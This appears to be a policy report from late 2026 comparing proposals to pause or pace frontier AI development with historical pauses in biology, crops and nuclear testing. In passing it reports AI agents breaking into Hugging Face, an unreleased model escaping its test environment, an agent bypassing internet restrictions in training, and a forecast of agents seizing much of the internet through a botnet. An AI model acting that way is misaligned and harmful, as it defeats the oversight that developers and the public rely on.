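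A halt on data centre construction could still slow AI development eventually, because larger training runs need more computing power. The effect would be gradual, since developers could keep training in existing data centres and build new ones in other states. It would also be poorly targeted, because a halt would reduce capacity for cloud services unrelated to frontier research.

A national halt would be harder to avoid. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for one in June 2026, as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January, and the FRONTIER Act is pending there. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. If pacing becomes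 necessary, they would rather set thresholds for dangerous automated research and move companies' resources from the riskiest work to safety and spreading the benefits of existing AI.

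## Proposals to pause frontier AI and how governments answered

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a general pause on training frontier models. Campaigners first asked for one in March 2023. Later proposals mostly moved away from a halt of fixed length, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began asking for slower progress.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

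The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The proposed pause would not have stopped other AI research or sales of GPT-4.

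The signatories did not say how to measure a system's power, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have told which training runs exceeded GPT-4. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Some critics doubted Musk's motives because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but lawmakers could have used the time, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

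In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement names no enforcer and sets no length for the prohibition, which would not affect existing models. It also sets no threshold for training runs, so a developer could claim that each new model fell short of superintelligence.

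The Sanders-Casar bill addresses this gap by pausing advanced AI development as well as banning superintelligence. Its ban is permanent, unlike the statement's. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Sanders arguing for a halt on the grounds that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not ease off the accelerator.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

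The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the American government to build the means to pace AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, counts 1,134 signatories. The Decoder's figure of more than 1,200 probably includes people who signed later. Their request is easier to support than a halt because it would not stop any development at first, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to slow development.

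Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been accelerating AI research since about the summer and because agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay's case for urgency depends heavily on this forecast.

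He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain a year or two before models became critically capable. The essay named no activity that every company would have to stop, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

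### How the 60 to 90 day wait would work

The second essay, dated 30 November, has more proposals that a regulator could enforce. Amodei wants risk assessments, mandatory testing, and government power to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Officials would have to follow a defined process, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to ask for such a process, because in June Commerce had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 with a letter that did not explain the danger.

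The waiting period would apply to a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. Suppose the wait starts when training ends, as it does under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. A developer that finished training on 1 March could not use the model to make future models more capable until 30 April under a 60-day wait, or 30 May under a 90-day one. Safety research would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

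Because work on the successor continues with older models, a 90-day wait delays it by less than 90 days. If research goes *s* times faster with the new model than with the old one, and the research for the successor takes longer than the wait, then:

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/*s*)

| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
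| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore has little effect while each new model is only slightly better at research than the last, but a large effect once models do most of the research. This suits Amodei's aim of preventing full recursive self-improvement rather than slowing ordinary development.

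Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the total effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and they are far below Häggström's total, which left out progress during the waits.

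Lifland's figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. A developer could release a series of modest upgrades and argue that none was significant, so a regulator would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass higher capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that he proposes no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified agency, such as the government's AI testing centre, set them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre would need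 far more money and staff to make these decisions for every frontier developer.

### OpenAI's limits relative to human intelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, sets out two principles. The first is that AI's intelligence relative to people should be limited, even if it behaves exactly as intended, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they cross each capability threshold. No other leading developer's proposal described here would limit an AI system that had passed its safety tests.

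OpenAI does not specify how long a halt would last, who would enforce it or what the threshold values would be. It wants shared standards and says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The other evaluations OpenAI would use alongside perplexity would have to detect such gains.

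| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers, or governments if developers did not act | The end of the period, with shared safety protocols in place |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed length | Nobody named | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
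| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing at first | None | Government, if it later chose to slow development | A later decision |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Progress above an agreed rate | Perhaps a year or two gained | Companies and governments, with evaluators checking | The terms of the agreement |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency | The end of the wait, which the agency could extend |
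| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Training or use above a capability threshold | No fixed length | A qualified agency | Matching improvements in safety |
| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | Progress beyond a capability threshold | No fixed length | Nobody named | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |

### Why the Trump administration refused

Reporters asked Trump about the slowdown on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States was ahead of China. According to Stanciuc, he allowed that guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

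Trump's argument about China is a reason not to slow down even if the danger is real, and the evidence for it belongs under international competition. He gave no evidence for his claim that the warnings are false. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) notes that it was unclear which powers he meant. He may have been thinking of the export controls used against Fable 5, which do not require a developer to test a model or delay training the next one.

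Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason on 14 September. He said he felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". But he did not rule out regulation. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that the administration is concerned about the technology and wants to regulate it "smartly". Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord, so the administration accepted voluntary controls but still rejected a slowdown.

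David Sacks had made Vance's accusation more bluntly in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI and crypto adviser. Responding to an essay about AI's dangers by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws. His remark predates the 2026 pacing proposals, and he no longer held the post by May 2026, so it is evidence of the administration's attitude in 2025, not an official answer to Amodei.

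Congress has been less united. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on 13 September that lawmakers should act so that "we can slow down", but he did not say which law would do this.

### Britain, the EU and China

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took the risk much more seriously than Trump did. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. He cited a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also found that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

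Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement rather than a pause. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for it: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Human control includes being able to step in when a system goes wrong, but none of the four gives officials a legal power to shut a model down. The government is instead asking companies to be transparent and offering to evaluate their models. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at a summit in November 2027. If Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, the summit will come too late to address the danger he describes.

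Members of the European Parliament negotiating the AI Act answered the 2023 letter that April. They shared its central concern but found some of its statements alarmist, and they promised rules for very powerful AI instead of a moratorium. Those rules became the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has relied on these duties rather than a halt in its response to the incidents of 2026.

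China has favoured international discussion over a halt. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds this move. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not restrict AI training in either country.

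### What companies stopped themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for a law.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned frontier training run | Existing products and safety work | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August |
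| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work; the pause did not cover less capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model; general release of some new frontier models | Sales of existing models, other research and smaller projects | At least six weeks for pretraining; no fixed date for the releases |

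Heath links OpenAI's August pause to an unreleased model that escaped its isolated test environment. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Press reports differ on the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India describes an agent that bypassed internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press cites agents that probed American government websites over the summer. Both incidents could have contributed. OpenAI says it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

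Anthropic says no incident or suspected incident caused its delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This suggests the time was useful, although outsiders cannot tell how serious the problems were.

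The hold on releases was partial. According to Tech Trenches, it covers some newer models until Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, and Tech Trenches dates updates of Fable and Mythos to 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

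Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and in the commercial race it is. But Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. The longer-term value of the delay is probably the security work, since a thief who copied the next model's weights could use the model without any of the company's safeguards.

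### Whether pacing is regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Vance did not say what hidden purpose he meant by "Trojan horse". Critics usually suspect that large companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The proposals exempt most of those competitors. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies. Anthropic's earlier framework, published in June 2026, covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, Quartz (2026) reports. A university laboratory or a start-up that adapts someone else's model would fall well below these thresholds.

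However, Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the revenue-based exemptions in such laws spare them the burden. A start-up that hopes to grow may have to prepare for the rules before it reaches the threshold, and the rules then weigh most, relative to revenue, on the smallest companies above it. If evaluators, audits and tests cost each developer $30 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million but 0.05% for one earning $60 billion. A heavily funded newcomer with no revenue could also be covered because of its research spending.

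The waiting period affects competition differently because its main burden is delay. It hurts the developer whose new model would speed up research the most, which is usually a leader like Anthropic or OpenAI. Its effect on a challenger depends on how lawmakers define "significantly greater capabilities". If they compare each model with the best in the industry, a challenger could use its new model immediately and close the gap. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, the challenger would have to wait too.

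Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver deserves more suspicion. Companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could use the agreement to protect their profits. A waiver could reduce that danger by covering only safety measures and letting officials attend the discussions. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or a law to start on safety measures, which weakens the case for a broad exemption.

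Amodei answers the general charge by arguing that voluntary action is not enough, since a single company that ignores safety could endanger the public. He compares AI with aviation and medicines, where the law requires companies to follow safety rules. He also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. An industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single lenient rulebook instead, with protection from lawsuits for every company that follows it.

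Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend than Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock says people at Anthropic call the draft a mistake, but he does not believe them. As a test, he suggests that Congress write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

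Other sceptics think companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that in June Anthropic talked of a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the essay may not have caused the rise. Anthropic had also told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

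The charge of regulatory capture is therefore fairly weak against the pacing proposals as written, but stronger against what Anthropic has lobbied for. A company with selfish motives can still be right about a danger, so Vance's suspicion is a reason for Congress to write the rules itself rather than go without any.

### Critics who think pacing is too weak

Many of Amodei's critics object that he asks for too little. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. After the second essay, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

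Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports the five principles but doubts that they will constrain a company that wants to evade them. Developers already test their models, and a reluctant one could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. The most concrete voluntary step was Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to give evaluators full employee-like access, but he says the companies have not done so because they want to protect their trade secrets.

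Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, and disputes over individual models seem unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts officials more than companies to weigh the public's interests. Amodei prefers thresholds to compute caps. A cap also restricts harmless research, and more efficient methods would gradually weaken it.

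Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement. If talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

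Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the concern about authoritarian states but still delay the benefits, so the answer would depend mainly on whether developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes they can.

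## Pauses that governments adopted for other technologies

Pauses in other fields have lasted for years. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops in about 1998, and in 1958 the three nuclear powers paused their weapons tests.

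### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

At a conference in the summer of 1973, researchers realised that they could splice together genes from very different organisms. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the biochemist Paul Berg took on the task. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. In an open letter that July, they asked researchers to wait until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them.

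The letter covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which according to Time's *Doomsday* were those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

No law backed the request, yet the National Library of Medicine says the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no violation came to light. Scientists also had to wait only until February 1975, when they agreed at the Asilomar conference in California to resume most of the experiments under safeguards that became stricter as the risk increased. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these safeguards into guidelines in June 1976.

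NIH (2026) describes its guidelines as a condition of its awards. A university that breaks them can therefore lose its grants, but a company that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them. The guidelines have lasted for fifty years, although NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments did not stop efforts to commercialize the technique. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt their riskier experiments, then let them resume the next year under a local ordinance.

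### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* traces the dispute to two groups of scientists who made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. When their work became known, flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In 2014, accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories revived the worry.

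On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause in new funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals, and a review of the studies' risks and benefits. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Privately funded laboratories could legally continue.

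The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, as the Congressional Research Service explained at the time. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish the policy in 2015. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, about two years late, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one. By then, NIH had exempted ten of the 21 projects it first halted. These exemptions probably made the delay easier to tolerate, because officials could let the studies they considered most useful resume without ending the pause.

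### GM crops in the EU, about 1998 to 2004

Companies needed approval to sell a GM crop in the EU, so governments could halt new sales by leaving applications undecided. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that five member states, the European Commission or both had blocked approvals through their actions and omissions, according to a summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Nobody had formally adopted a moratorium. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes a political decision to withhold approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The moratorium therefore had no agreed end date, and applicants had no official text setting out what would end it.

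The lack of a formal decision also let the Commission deny that a moratorium existed. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006) reports that the Commission pointed to more than 30 GM food and feed products that the EU had approved.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew about 80% of the world's GM crops, took the dispute to the WTO in 2003. They alleged that the moratorium had begun in October 1998, but in its final report of September 2006, the WTO panel found a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, when the case began. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* says the panel ruled that the EU had broken trade rules by causing "undue delays". The delays affected 24 products, according to IISD, a research institute.

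The general moratorium had already ended by the time of the ruling, because the EU had approved a type of sweet maize in 2004, so the panel made no recommendation about it. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, published by the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the ruling does not make every moratorium on GM products unlawful. This is a fair reading, since the panel faulted the delay and dismissed the other claims against the general moratorium. The panel was harsher on countries that had banned products the EU had already approved, because those countries lacked sufficient scientific evidence for their bans.

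The crop moratorium did not stop companies from developing GM crops or selling them elsewhere, but it may have had effects outside Europe. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests from 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a treaty. Britain joined the talks and stopped testing too. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing, and a scientific adviser had helped convince the administration that it could detect violations, according to a reference article from EBSCO.

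The United States initially suspended nuclear testing for one year. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice first. From then on, the moratorium continued only as long as each government chose not to test.

The treaty talks stalled over inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver. In March 1960 the Soviet Union proposed a voluntary moratorium on all major tests, but Western governments would not agree to one without adequate means of detection, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

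The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and four days later President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests. A chronology republished by ICAAD, an advocacy group, lists two Soviet explosions that October, estimated at 30 and 50 megatons. Tests of that size take months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly preparing them during the moratorium. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused in November to promise another halt before a treaty. He argued that after the Soviet breach it was only fair for the United States to continue its weapons programme.

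The tests increased public alarm about fallout, which helped push the governments back into negotiations. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. It left out underground tests, which produced much less fallout and were hard to tell apart from earthquakes at a distance. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 113 countries joined later. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades.

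### What the pauses have in common

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | GM crops | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New ability to combine genes | Bird flu experiments and laboratory accidents | Public distrust and demands for stricter rules | Fallout and hopes for a treaty |
| Decision-maker | A committee of scientists | White House and health department | Five member states, the Commission or both | The American, British and Soviet governments |
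| Lever | A public request, then conditions on grants | Federal funding | Approvals | Control of their own weapons programmes |
| Scope | The most dangerous experiments | Some work on three kinds of virus | New GM products in the EU | Test explosions |
| Length | 7 months to the conference, 23 to the guidelines | 3 years and 2 months | About 5½ years | 2 years and 10 months |
| Exit condition | A conference and containment methods | A new federal policy | Stricter rules, never formally stated | A treaty, with no binding date |
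| Result | Guidelines still in force in 2026 | Case-by-case review | Approvals under stricter rules; WTO ruling against the delay | Collapse, then a partial ban |

**Government control of money or approvals** comes closest to explaining why officials could act. In three of the cases, they could stop the activity without a new law by withholding money or approval. Recombinant DNA was the exception, because scientists stopped before NIH had attached any conditions to its grants.

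The EU has the same kind of control over the release of frontier models, but not over their training. In the United States, private investors pay for frontier training and developers need no federal approval to begin it, so withholding research grants would achieve little. Export controls let the Commerce Department take Fable 5 offline, but they could not stop American staff from training a model.

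A pause should also be easier to arrange if **few actors have to comply**. Three governments could stop nearly all nuclear tests, and the gain-of-function pause initially covered 21 projects. Recombinant DNA is again an exception, since laboratories in many countries could have done the experiments. The crop moratorium bound every company that wanted to sell a new GM product, although a few governments could maintain it. But a single member of a small group can end the arrangement, as happened with nuclear tests. Frontier AI meets the condition fairly well because it has few developers, but they work in rival countries, and others may catch up later.

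Participants in a pause can trust one another more easily when violations are visible. Governments could detect a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and European inspectors could test grain for inserted genes. Laboratory research is much harder to observe, because a funder can read applications and published papers but does not see every experiment. In 1977, for example, researchers in San Francisco used genetic material that NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later. Even when violations are visible, a pause can fail. The nuclear testing moratorium ended after the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. Outsiders can see a company release an AI model but usually cannot see it start a training run, so any agreement to pause AI development would need ways to check compliance.

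A stated end might make a pause more acceptable to the people who have to stop work. Recombinant DNA researchers were waiting for a planned conference, and virologists for a new policy. But the crop moratorium lasted longest, with no end date or formal condition for ending it. The nuclear powers began with a one-year pause and then continued it without a set term.

A pause can last longer than planned even when it has a stated exit condition. Officials took about two years longer than expected to replace the gain-of-function pause, partly because it had not stopped the work of the people writing the new policy. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would avoid this problem unless an agency extended it. Under his capability thresholds, however, a model could remain blocked for as long as officials found the evidence of safety inadequate.

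None of the four conditions holds in every case, but every pause was narrow. Biologists continued most genetic research, and virologists could still study the viruses in other ways. Seed companies kept selling GM crops outside Europe. The nuclear powers kept building bombs. A halt to all frontier training would be far broader relative to the industry, because developers' future products depend on that training. Amodei's waiting period and a release hold are both closer in scope to the pauses that governments have accepted.

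These cases also bear on whether commercial competition rules out a pause. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The crop moratorium fits this claim, since seed companies did not stop voluntarily. It also shows that governments can restrain an industry that objects, if companies need government permission to sell.

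### Why the successful cases may mislead

People forget the pauses that governments rejected or abandoned early. Anyone who studies only adopted pauses will therefore overestimate how often pauses succeed, and may attribute the pauses to conditions that were equally present when governments refused to pause.

The hydrogen bomb shows that the first three conditions are not enough to produce a pause. All three held: the American government controlled all the money, only two countries were in a position to build the bomb soon, and a full-scale test would have been easy to detect. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to develop the bomb, but in January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered the work to continue.

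Homeland Security News Wire mentions 1990s attempts to limit cryptography alongside Asilomar as efforts to manage a new technology's risks, but the attempts to limit cryptography mostly failed. The American government dropped its plan for an encryption chip that officials could unlock, and by 2000 it had relaxed most export limits on encryption software.

Despite this objection, the four cases show that governments can enforce a pause for years and that officials tend to miss their own deadlines. But they cannot show how likely a government is to adopt a pause in frontier AI. Estimating that likelihood would require a list of comparable proposals that includes the rejected ones.

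### The 2025 order on dangerous gain-of-function research

Trump rejects a slowdown in AI, but on 5 May 2025 he ordered a pause in funding for some biological research. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. The term covers work on an infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

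The order on gain-of-function research replaced a 2024 oversight policy before a new one was ready. The 2024 policy was due to take effect the day after the order, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, NIH gave institutions 12 days to review all their projects and report any that met the new definition (Elliott, 2025).

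The new policy was due within 120 days, by 2 September 2025, but is dated 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for research that meets the definition. If a project only might meet it, an independent body must review the project before an agency can fund it. The policy also covers creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

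The suspension continued after the policy appeared. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end when agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review body. One part of the policy required the guidance by 17 November, but another part allows until January 2027. On 24 November, more than 18 months after the order, Harvard Medical School still listed the research as paused. Projects that meet the definition will not resume when the suspension ends, because they will fall under the permanent ban.

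Some of the paused work seems to pose little of the danger that prompted the order. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis. Critics say the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, says the policy's uncertain wording could make it too lax or too strict. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the country will be less prepared for future outbreaks.

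The ban does not cover all private research. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report dangerous work they do with other funding, but a laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any legislation it required. The 2026 policy still says that Congress would have to act to stop all such work, and it leaves the options to a working group. The administration has therefore accepted a pause mainly on research it was already funding, although private laboratories are the closest parallel to frontier AI developers.

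Its treatment of AI in biology is also more permissive. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The restrictions apply when researchers propose to make a dangerous agent that they designed this way. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI's use in the field instead of cutting off funding for that use.

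The administration also views China differently in the two cases. The 2025 order treats China as a source of risk, citing COVID-19 as a warning and ending American funding for dangerous research there. On AI, Trump treats China as a competitor.

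## International competition and the verification of a pause

Many opponents of a pause argue that a country that stops alone loses ground without making the world safer, because its rival builds the dangerous models anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The paper then argues against the position. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

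### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each choose to pause or race. The prize is the economic and military advantage of advanced AI, worth 100 in total. The countries split it 50-50 if they act alike, while a country that races alone gets 90 and leaves 10 for the other. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each country a further amount, *L*. Its probability is 5% if both pause, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. Each country's expected payoff is:

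payoff = chance of no catastrophe × share of the prize − chance of catastrophe × *L*

For a country racing alone, this gives 0.85 × 90 − 0.15*L*, or 76.5 − 0.15*L*.

| What a country does | Payoff | *L* = 100 | *L* = 400 | *L* = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 47.5 − 0.05*L* | 42.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Races alone | 76.5 − 0.15*L* | 61.5 | 16.5 | −43.5 |
| Pauses alone | 8.5 − 0.15*L* | −6.5 | −51.5 | −111.5 |
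| Races, and so does its rival | 40 − 0.2*L* | 20 | −40 | −120 |

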